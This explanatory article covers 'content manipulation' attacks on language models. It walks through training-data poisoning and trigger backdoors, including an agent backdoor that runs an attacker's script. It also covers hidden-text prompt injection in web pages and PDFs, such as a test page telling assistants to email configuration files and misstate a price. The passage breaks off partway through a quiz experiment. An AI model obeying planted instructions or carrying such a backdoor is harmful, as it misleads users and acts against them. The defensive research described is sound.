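# Content manipulation in large language models: how planted content attacks users and skews answers

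## What is content manipulation, and how does it differ from attacking a model directly?

Content manipulation is a class of security risk in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone plants harmful or misleading material in the data that a model consumes or produces, and the model's output then harms the people who rely on it. The harm may be a script that runs in a reader's browser, a hidden flaw in code that a programmer asked for, or a recommendation that a seller has rigged. Typically, the victim asked an ordinary question and took the answer at face value.

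The term "content manipulation" comes from 0DIN (the 0Day Investigative Network), Mozilla's programme that pays outside researchers to find flaws in AI models. Other security bodies catalogue the same attacks but mostly sort them by technique, so they appear under several headings.

### How text gets into a model and out again

A language model is trained on an enormous body of text, called training data, much of it copied from public web pages. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. The longest stage, pre-training, gives the model its general command of language and facts. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adapts it to particular tasks with a smaller set of examples. What the model learns is spread across its weights, so nobody can tell which web page a piece of it came from just by inspecting them.

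Data poisoning means adding or altering training material to change how the trained model behaves. Some poisoned behaviour shows all the time, such as a bias in favour of one brand. A backdoor instead stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or condition, called its trigger, activates it.

A trained model's answer depends on its input as well as its weights. The input contains what the user typed and usually much that the user never sees. The company running the application puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the top. Many applications also use retrieval, in which the software fetches pages or documents that look relevant and adds them to the input before the model answers. AI search engines and assistants that summarise email work this way.

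All of this reaches the model as one run of text. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page, but this learned tendency can fail. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a fetched page that reads like an order. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content, such as a web page or email, which a model reads and may obey. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, gives the example of an instruction inside an image attached to an email. The attacker hopes that the image-processing software has weaker defences than the chat window.

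Planted text can manipulate an answer without containing any instructions. A page containing lies is enough if retrieval picks it up and the model repeats it. A related commercial practice is generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or altering content so that AI answers mention or favour it. A lot of GEO is ordinary marketing, and people will disagree about where it becomes manipulation.

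Some assistants also keep notes between conversations, for instance on the user's job or diet, and add them to the input in later conversations. Planting a false fact or instruction in those notes is called memory poisoning.

Finally, the model produces an answer, which is only text. The application decides whether to show it as plain characters, format it as part of a web page, or hand it to another program. Output handling is whatever the application does to the answer before displaying it or passing it on. If the application puts the answer into a web page without checking it, the browser may treat part of it as code and run it. Making a trusted page run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser is called cross-site scripting (XSS), an old problem in web security. XSS is one form of client-side exploitation, which covers any attack that takes effect in the user's browser or app rather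 than on the server.

### 0DIN's definition and its example

Mozilla announced its 0DIN programme in *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, with the aim of looking beyond the application layer for flaws in the models themselves. Under 0DIN's terms of October 2026, a report earns between $500 and $15,000. Content manipulation is rated "High" severity and earns up to $5,000. The only category of model flaw that starts higher is extracting the weights and design of a closed model so that someone else can copy it.

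0DIN defines content manipulation as "injecting harmful or misleading elements into the data that the model consumes or produces". The definition names two methods: poisoning the training data, and guiding the model to generate code and scripts that affect end users. The bounty terms use a shorter definition but add that the injection must work "predictably". Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, so a single misleading answer is weak evidence of an attack. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

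In the programme's example, an attacker poisons publicly available training text by adding malicious instructions too subtle for a reader to notice. A developer then retrains its model on that text. Nothing visible happens until a secret trigger phrase appears in a conversation, when the model writes harmful code into its answer. When a web page displays the answer, the code runs in the reader's browser.

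0DIN offers this as an example and cites no actual incident. For the attack to work, the developer must collect the text and fail to filter it out. Training must then tie the phrase to the code firmly enough that the link survives everything else the model learns, which researchers can test by experiment. Finally, somebody must enter the phrase. The victim does not know the phrase, so the attacker must either pick wording that ordinary users will type anyway or get it into the input another way, such as through a page that the application retrieves.

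The last requirement, that the web page treats the answer as live code, lies outside the model. This seems to conflict with 0DIN's own rule that an eligible model bug must exist in the model and not in the software around it. A researcher who reproduced the example exactly would have found one flaw in the model and one in the web page.

### The same chatbot, attacked from two sides

In a direct prompt attack, the person using the model types the attack into it. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to break its safety rules. In another example, which 0DIN lists under prompt injection, a researcher poses as an authorised administrator and gets a customer support chatbot to disclose another customer's transaction history. The table compares typical cases.

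| | Direct prompt attack | Content manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the hostile text | The person using the model, in their own messages | An outsider, through training text, a web page, a document, an email or a stored memory |
| Who suffers the harm | Usually the company running the model, or a third party such as another customer | The person relying on the answer |
| When the harm appears | In the same conversation, often at once | When a question brings the planted text into play: perhaps minutes later for a web page, months later for training data |
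| What the user can see | The whole attack, since the user wrote it | As a rule, only a normal-looking answer |

Suppose an online shop sells goods from many independent sellers and runs a chatbot to help customers choose. A customer tells the chatbot that he is a manager testing the discount system, and keeps rewording the claim until the chatbot agrees to sell him a $60 kettle for $1. The shop either honors the price and loses $59, or refuses and may be embarrassed by a screenshot of the chat. Nobody has deceived the customer, and the shop can read the whole attack in its logs.

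Now suppose the attacker is one of the sellers. She adds a passage to her kettle's product description, in white letters on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to call this kettle the safest on sale and leave out the complaints about its lid. A second customer asks the chatbot which kettle would suit a house with small children. The software retrieves the product descriptions, the chatbot follows the hidden instructions, and the customer, who sees only a helpful paragraph, buys the kettle with the bad lid. Unless the shop also records the retrieved text, its log shows only a polite question and a polite reply, with nothing that points to the seller.

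The seller could instead have posted visible fake reviews, with no instruction to the chatbot in them, and let it summarise them as if they were genuine. Or she could have planted praise for the kettle on public forums in the hope that the next generation of models would be trained on it. That would be slower and much harder to target, but if it worked it would also reach people who had never visited the shop.

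### Where the standard catalogues put it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Content manipulation spans at least three entries in the 2025 list.

The first is LLM01, prompt injection. An earlier edition, OWASP's *LLM01*, divides it into direct injection by a malicious user and indirect injection through outside sources an attacker can control. The seller's hidden passage is indirect injection.

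OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering at three stages: pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding, which converts text into numerical vectors. Retrieval software commonly uses these vectors to find passages by meaning. OWASP also warns that a backdoor may leave a model's behaviour unchanged until its trigger appears, which makes it hard to find by testing. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass on a model's output without checking it enough, which can lead to cross-site scripting (XSS).

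These numbers are already out of date because OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August 2026. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the same ten risks, with one renamed, but most have moved. Prompt injection is still first, poisoning is now fifth, and improper output handling has dropped from fifth to tenth, so "LLM05" now needs a year to identify a risk. A high rank does not necessarily mean that there are many known attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP acknowledged prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but it also means that the ranking depends heavily on practitioners' judgement.

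MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS*, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Technique AML.T0020 is training data poisoning, which 0DIN still cites under its older name, "Poison Training Data". AML.T0051 is prompt injection, which can be direct, indirect or triggered. A triggered injection is a planted prompt that takes effect when some action or event occurs in the victim's environment. It needs no poisoned training data, so "triggered" means something different here than it does for backdoors.

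ATLAS also classifies harm separately from method. Under "External Harms", it lists user harm (AML.T0048.003), which covers harm to individuals rather than organisations. An analyst recording the kettle case would therefore need one code for what the seller did (indirect injection) and another for what happened to the customer (user harm).

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a taxonomy with two views. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes an effect view for auditors assessing a system's risks and a lifecycle view for developers. The effect view is divided into three domains, which are security, ethics and performance. For content manipulation, 0DIN cites two of AVID's security labels, "data poisoning" and "ingest poisoning", and one ethics label, "deliberative misinformation". Using both domains suits the subject well, since a rigged recommendation may mislead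 users without breaching a system's security.

### Loose borders

0DIN's own categories overlap. It describes prompt injection as inserting hidden or malicious instructions into "user prompts, system messages, or external data sources". External data sources include the seller's product description, which also fits content manipulation because it is data that the model consumes. 0DIN also cites OWASP's poisoning entry and AVID's misinformation label under both categories.

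The content manipulation entry has the opposite problem, because its references are narrower than its text. Apart from the misinformation label, the references all concern poisoning, but the definition also covers what a model produces. It expressly includes scripts that affect end users, for which OWASP's LLM05 would be the obvious citation. OWASP's categories overlap too. Its data poisoning scenarios include an attacker who biases a model's outputs through prompt injection, which need not involve the training data.

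0DIN accepts application bugs only where a prompt injection leads to an unauthorised action: reading data, changing data or running a command. A chatbot that steers a parent towards the wrong kettle has done none of these, so the finding could qualify only as a flaw in the model, and content manipulation is the natural category. 0DIN seems to recognise that these distinctions are hard to apply. It recommends that researchers send a short abstract first, and promises a decision on scope within three business days.

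### Does it deserve to be a class of its own?

The argument for treating content manipulation as a separate class of attack is based on who the victim is. In *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) sort attacks first by target (the user, the model or a third party) and consider this the most useful way to divide them. In one of their attacks on users, an intruder alters a lawyer's request for relevant precedents so that it asks for fictional cases, and the lawyer then acts on the result. Their taxonomy only partly supports a separate class for content manipulation, since it leaves out training backdoors and mainly considers attackers who intercept messages between user and model. But their reason for grouping attacks by target still applies, because each target implies a different attack strategy and different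 security concerns.

Content manipulation and direct attacks differ most clearly in who can notice them. A direct attack leaves its text in the operator's logs, and the user knows about it from the start. Planted content may leave traces on a stranger's website or in a training set that only the developer can inspect, while the affected user has no idea that anything went wrong. A company that tests its chatbot only by having staff try to break it through the chat window will miss this kind of manipulation.

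One argument against treating content manipulation as a separate class is that it largely shares its techniques with direct attacks. Wording that overrides a chatbot's instructions when a user types it may also do so from a web page, because the model has no dependable way to tell an instruction from information. Reducing that weakness helps against both kinds of attack. The label also groups faults that need quite different remedies. Vetting training data does not stop a web page from running unchecked scripts, and fixing the display code does not correct a biased summary. This may be why other taxonomies use different categories. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

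On balance, content manipulation is a useful class for describing harm because it draws attention to people whom a list of techniques can easily leave out. But it doesn't show what an engineer should fix, which depends on where the planted content got in.

### Four points of entry

The earliest point at which an attacker can plant content is training. Text planted there can affect anyone who uses the resulting model. MITRE notes that the behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible, so taking down the page does not fix a model already trained on it. However, the attacker does not control whether or when the text takes effect, since the developer may never collect the page, and months can pass before a model trained on it reaches the public.

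The next point is reading, when an application fetches pages, documents or email. The attacker only has to publish or send something, and can often check the result the same day by asking the chatbot a question. The reach is narrower, limited to people whose requests pull in that text while it stays up.

Planted content often gets into a model's memory through something the model reads, such as a page or email that contains an instruction to save a note. A poisoned note usually affects a single user, but it can keep affecting that user's conversations about other things long after the original page is gone.

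The last point is the output, where careless handling can cause an answer to run as a script. An attacker may also change the answer on its way back to the user, even if the model worked correctly. Derner and colleagues describe attackers who do this by intercepting the traffic between user and model, or by setting up a fraudulent service that forwards queries to a real one.

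## How can altered training data plant a bias or a hidden trigger?

Many developers begin collecting pre-training text with Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Their software reduces each page to plain text, then discards pages that look too short, too repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Far too much text remains for anyone to read it all.

Training software then feeds this text to the model in small batches. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The software treats poisoned text the same way as all other text. If a few hundred documents show the same odd phrase followed by the same kind of text, each one shifts the weights in the same direction.

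Accurate training data usually outweighs a few errors, so a model still learns the capital of France if a few pages get it wrong and thousands get it right. But if a phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, no clean text shows the model what should follow it. The model can learn to write nonsense after that phrase and still predict everything else as before.

The main difference between a backdoor and an untriggered bias or falsehood is that a backdoor largely avoids competing information and public scrutiny. A planted claim that one car brand is safer than another, for example, has to compete with everything else on the web about those cars, and anyone can see and check the answers it affects. Experiments on the two kinds of attack have given different results, especially on whether later training removes the poison.

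### Getting altered text into a dataset

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could. Many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to serve different pictures to later users. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

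Even a much smaller share can change a model's output. The researchers altered 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. In 60% of cases, this changed how the model classified a chosen image.

The second method is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. The snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when it would reach a particular article and edit the text just before. The snapshot would keep the edit even if volunteers undid it within minutes.

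Carlini and colleagues did not alter any public data. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none. After they warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied, six adopted checks that show whether a file has changed since it was collected. The $60 figure is therefore best treated as a past cost, though people can still post text on the web without buying a domain.

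### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is a great deal of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

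The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for balancing model size against data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

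Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and they found that an increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken text.

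The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The experiment did not test any number in between, so the threshold could be well under 250.

The poison's share of the largest dataset follows from the paper's token counts. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or about 0.00016%

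The poisoned documents made up roughly one token in 620,000 of the larger model's training data. For the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the data. The larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, as was previously assumed, the largest dataset would have required about 155,000 documents of this length.

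Souly and colleagues also tested a less destructive backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They took a published, partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model, with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

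The pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they used.

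The order of the data mattered in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean ones followed, the backdoor in Llama almost disappeared. An outsider who posts text on the web can't control that order.

The study is strong evidence that adding clean data does not protect a model against a simple backdoor, but much weaker evidence about complicated ones. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The experimenters also put the poison directly into the dataset, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

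### Falsehoods and biases without a trigger

An attacker who wants to spread a falsehood may not need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, mixed false medical articles into The Pile, a public collection of training text. The researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the articles were for research on preventing misinformation, and it generated 50,000 of them for less than $100.

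The researchers first made the false articles 0.5% or 1% of the training text for models with 1.3 billion parameters, then tried far smaller amounts. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 articles, produced a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that at the same level of poisoning, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Because clean models also make medical mistakes, the 4.8% increase is the better measure of the poison's effect.

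In the tests, the models continued phrases such as a disease name followed by "treatment" or "risks". The results show what the models had learned from their training text, but commercial chatbots go through further training before release.

TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the planted articles must make up the same share of the data as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors do not need a constant share, but they did not test falsehoods. Share may well matter more for a false claim about vaccines, because the training data also contains a large amount of accurate text on the subject.

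Further training seems to remove much of this kind of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

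The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured brand 52.5% of the time. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this rose to 71.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean chat and safety examples, and the figure fell to 54.0%, against 51.3% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its bias, while the largest kept about 14%. If that trend continues, a seller would gain little from planting brand bias in pre-training. However, the trend comes only from small models, and the test compared probabilities of prepared sentences, not recommendations a customer would read.

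Poisoned fine-tuning data may create a narrower bias. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained two small models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all mislabelled as benign, to 1,000 ordinary alerts. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in a separate test, while their overall accuracy rose from about 18% before fine-tuning to 82.7%.

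This result could reflect a well-hidden blind spot, or the model could simply be calling every alert benign. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that did this would have scored about as well and also dismissed every alert from Alice. The paper gives no separate result for malicious alerts from other users, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

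The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write exploitable code when the prompt named a certain year, and the models kept doing so after safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the safety training included adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

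Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors through fine-tuning, with full control of the process. They showed that a backdoor can be hard to remove once it exists, but not whether a stranger could plant one through the public web.

Souly and colleagues found backdoors easier to remove. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 of these examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have trouble writing them.

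Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor could survive the whole process. Their backdoor targeted agents, which are models whose output a computer carries out as commands. It made the agent issue a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so the same command can be used for many different attacks.

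The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data only, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. The first imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The second stated the association in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. The technical prose worked much better. They suggest that a model treats the stated association as a fact about the world, which clean training never contradicts, whereas clean conversations can overwrite an imitated pattern of replies.

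They also tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on computers at Anthropic. The table gives the results for the prose version after all the clean training.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
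| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures can be much higher than the success rate on a single try, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared even once. A score of 92.7% on that measure could mean a single-try success rate as low as 8%. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is reasonable for an agent that works all day, but less so for a chatbot that a user asks one question.

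A more serious limitation is the amount of poisoned text the attack needs. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker must get about 500,000 documents into the dataset. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each, and that figure comes from a single training run. Planting a specific command therefore seems to take far more text than planting gibberish, at least in models of this size.

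Larger models retained the command backdoor better than smaller ones, but lost more of the brand bias in Graf and colleagues' experiment. This may be because ordinary chat training includes many comparisons and balanced answers, which counteract favouritism, but nothing that resembles the trigger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Both also tested only models of up to a few billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

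### Why ordinary tests miss the poison

Developers usually judge a new model by its scores on standard tests, which a backdoor barely affects. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for the clean model. On a set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command. Testing the models before they learned the conversation format would not have helped much either, because the backdoor was still weak.

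Standard tests can also miss planted falsehoods, even though these need no trigger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks. A test can reveal a falsehood only if it covers the right subject, and a general benchmark may contain few questions on any particular vaccine.

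Alber and colleagues caught many of the false statements with software that broke a model's answer into simple claims, such as a drug treating a disease, and looked for each one in a database of about 416,000 medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. This works in medicine because there is a large body of accepted knowledge to check against. There is no such reference for a claim that one kettle is nicer than another. Checking answers also cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

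### 0DIN's example, link by link

In 0DIN's example, a secret phrase makes a poisoned model write code that attacks the reader's browser. Each step inside the model now has at least partial support, but none of these experiments combined all the steps. The table doesn't cover the web page that runs the code.

| Link | What experiments have shown | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text gets into the training data | Graf and colleagues simulated comments that passed one open set of filters | A live attack, or success against a commercial developer's private filters |
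| A reader would not notice the poison | Hu and colleagues' poison reads like ordinary technical writing | That it would escape a search for suspicious commands |
| Training ties the phrase to a behaviour | Souly and colleagues did this with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters | The same result in the largest models |
| The behaviour is harmful code | Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command in an agent | A chatbot that adds a browser script to its answer |
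| The backdoor survives later training | Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three clean stages | Survival in a full commercial training process |
| Someone enters the phrase | Hu and colleagues found a trigger that could occur naturally on a target's computer | A phrase that ordinary chatbot users would type |

Graf and colleagues examined the first link most closely. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with their own text and ran the copies through publicly available processing tools. The new text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters.

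Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for lower success. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker skipped those pages, about 6,300 posted comments would be enough, based on the same figures.

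Someone with automated software could manage this number, but it is probably too optimistic. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the study could not measure spam protection that runs on a site's own server. The simulated comments were also short, averaging about 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

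Paid advertising proved useless for this purpose. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages and found no text adverts, because adverts normally load only when a browser opens the page.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. In a different attack, designed to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger phrase survived in 6.7%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore be a serious obstacle to 0DIN's attacker, who needs an exact phrase and working code to survive intact, but it would do much less to stop someone from spreading a plausible lie.

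Hu and colleagues' study makes it more plausible that an attacker could train a model to output working code, such as a browser script, instead of gibberish. A browser script can be a fixed piece of text, like the command they planted, so a model could probably learn it in a similar way. But their agents wrote commands as part of their normal work. Inserting a script into an answer about holiday plans is a different behaviour, and it may need more or less poisoned data. The study also leaves open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to each situation, such as a coding model that inserts a different flaw into each program.

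Victims will not type a very rare secret phrase by chance, but testers would also type a common one, and the web would be full of clean text containing it. As with the file-path trigger, an attacker could compromise by choosing words that are common among the intended victims and rare elsewhere. For a chatbot, that might be the name of a small company or an unusual medicine. The attack would reach fewer people, but the attacker would have a fair idea of who they were.

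## How does hidden text in a page, email or document change an answer?

An attacker with no influence over a model's training can still plant text in a web page, email or uploaded file that the model later reads. The user doesn't have to type a trigger phrase, because an ordinary request such as "summarise this" brings the planted text into the model's input. The attack usually depends on the software sending the model words that the user can't see, and on the model following those words as instructions when it should treat them only as content.

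### One page, from source to answer

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, followed this process with a fake council web page about bin collections. The visible text gave the collection days and the price of an annual subscription (£52). Saxton added six instructions for any AI assistant that read the page: write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and say that the subscription was free. Five were invisible to human readers, and the sixth was in a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

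Saxton then asked an assistant about the bins. The assistant's software first extracted the page's text. A web page arrives as HTML, the source text a browser uses to draw the page, and an assistant's software often pulls out the words without drawing anything. Saxton's extractor ignored the styling, so it passed on the visible note, a block styled not to appear, a line of white text on a white background and a line inside a one-pixel box. It dropped the other two instructions, which were in a comment (a note in the source that browsers don't show) and in alt text (a description of an image for people who can't see it).

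Next, the application joined the extracted text to its own standing instructions and Saxton's question. Nothing in the combined text showed which lines a person could have seen, so the four surviving hidden instructions looked the same as the collection days.

Saxton tried three routes: a question from a phone, a run set up like a scheduled job, and a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent.

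Finally, the application displayed the answer, which is normally all the user sees. This one came with a warning about the planted text. If the model had followed that text and called the subscription free, the user would have read a plain statement about the price, with no sign of where it came from.

This was a small test of one home-built system, and most of the planted commands had nothing to do with bins, which probably made them easier to recognise. Saxton uses separate software to block risky actions once an assistant has read a web page, rather than relying on the model to recognise the next attempt. That would stop the email to an outside address but not the false price, because that attack needs no action beyond the answer itself.

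### What the model receives and the reader doesn't

Which hidden text reaches a model depends on the software that extracts the page's content. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, gave models each page's full HTML source as well as its visible text, so the models received comments that Saxton's extractor would have dropped. The researchers built 282 web pages, half of them clean and half with an instruction hidden by one of eight randomly assigned methods.

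Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, two models that anyone can download, each wrote a one-paragraph summary of every page. Verma and Yadav judged by hand that the hidden instructions had influenced 41 of Llama's 140 summaries (29%) and 22 of Gemma's 140 (16%). The table compares their results with Saxton's.

| Where the instruction was | What a person sees | Did it reach the model in Saxton's test? | Successes in Verma and Yadav's test |
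|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the source | Nothing | No | Llama 12, Gemma 7 |
| Alt text of an image | Usually nothing | No | None |
| Block styled not to appear | Nothing | Yes | None |
| White text on white | Blank space | Yes | Not tested |
| One-pixel box | Nothing noticeable | Yes | Not tested |
| Fully transparent text | Blank space | Not tested | Llama 10, Gemma 9 |
| Page description in the metadata | Nothing | Not tested | Llama 17, Gemma 6 |
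| Hidden script block | Nothing | Not tested | Llama 2, Gemma 0 |

Verma and Yadav's other two methods, a label for screen readers and an encoded attribute, never worked. The counts can't be used to rank the methods, because random assignment put some methods on more pages than others. Still, it makes sense that the metadata description did well with Llama, since web authors use that field to say what a page is about, and a summariser needs that information.

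The study has weaknesses as a measure of deception. The hidden instruction in Verma and Yadav's example made the model write like a pirate, which readers would easily notice. The page was a set of "customer reviews" made of meaningless business jargon, and a model with so little to summarise may be more likely to follow a hidden instruction. The researchers report that summaries of clean and altered pages differed considerably in meaning, as measured by an automatic score. But they don't report how much two summaries of the same clean page differ, so some of that gap may be ordinary variation.

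In documents, too, what people see can differ from what software extracts. A PDF often contains a text layer, separate from the visible page, that lets people search and copy its words. Software that reads this layer picks up tiny white letters as easily as large black ones. If the software instead works from a picture of the page, it receives roughly what a person would see, so white letters on a white background would not normally reach the model.

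### Why a model may obey what it reads

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text the model reads. Until then, most people studying prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's browser and read the open page, so instructions on that page affected its answers even when the user couldn't see them.

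Researchers have compared a language model reading untrusted text to a computer running an untrusted program, because the model may follow instructions hidden in the text. Conventional software can often avoid this problem by separating commands from data. A shop's database, for example, can receive a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model receives both instructions and data through a single channel, and the markers that developers add don't reliably keep them apart.

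A rule against following any instructions in a document would also stop the assistant from handling many ordinary requests. Someone who uploads a form and asks for help wants the assistant to follow the instructions printed on it. The assistant has to work out which instructions are relevant to the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that seem relevant.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested the effect of hidden text with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of one version of the PDF also contained a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, a phrase from *The Shining* and a sixth algebra problem. Howard gave the file to Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked each for a complete answer sheet.

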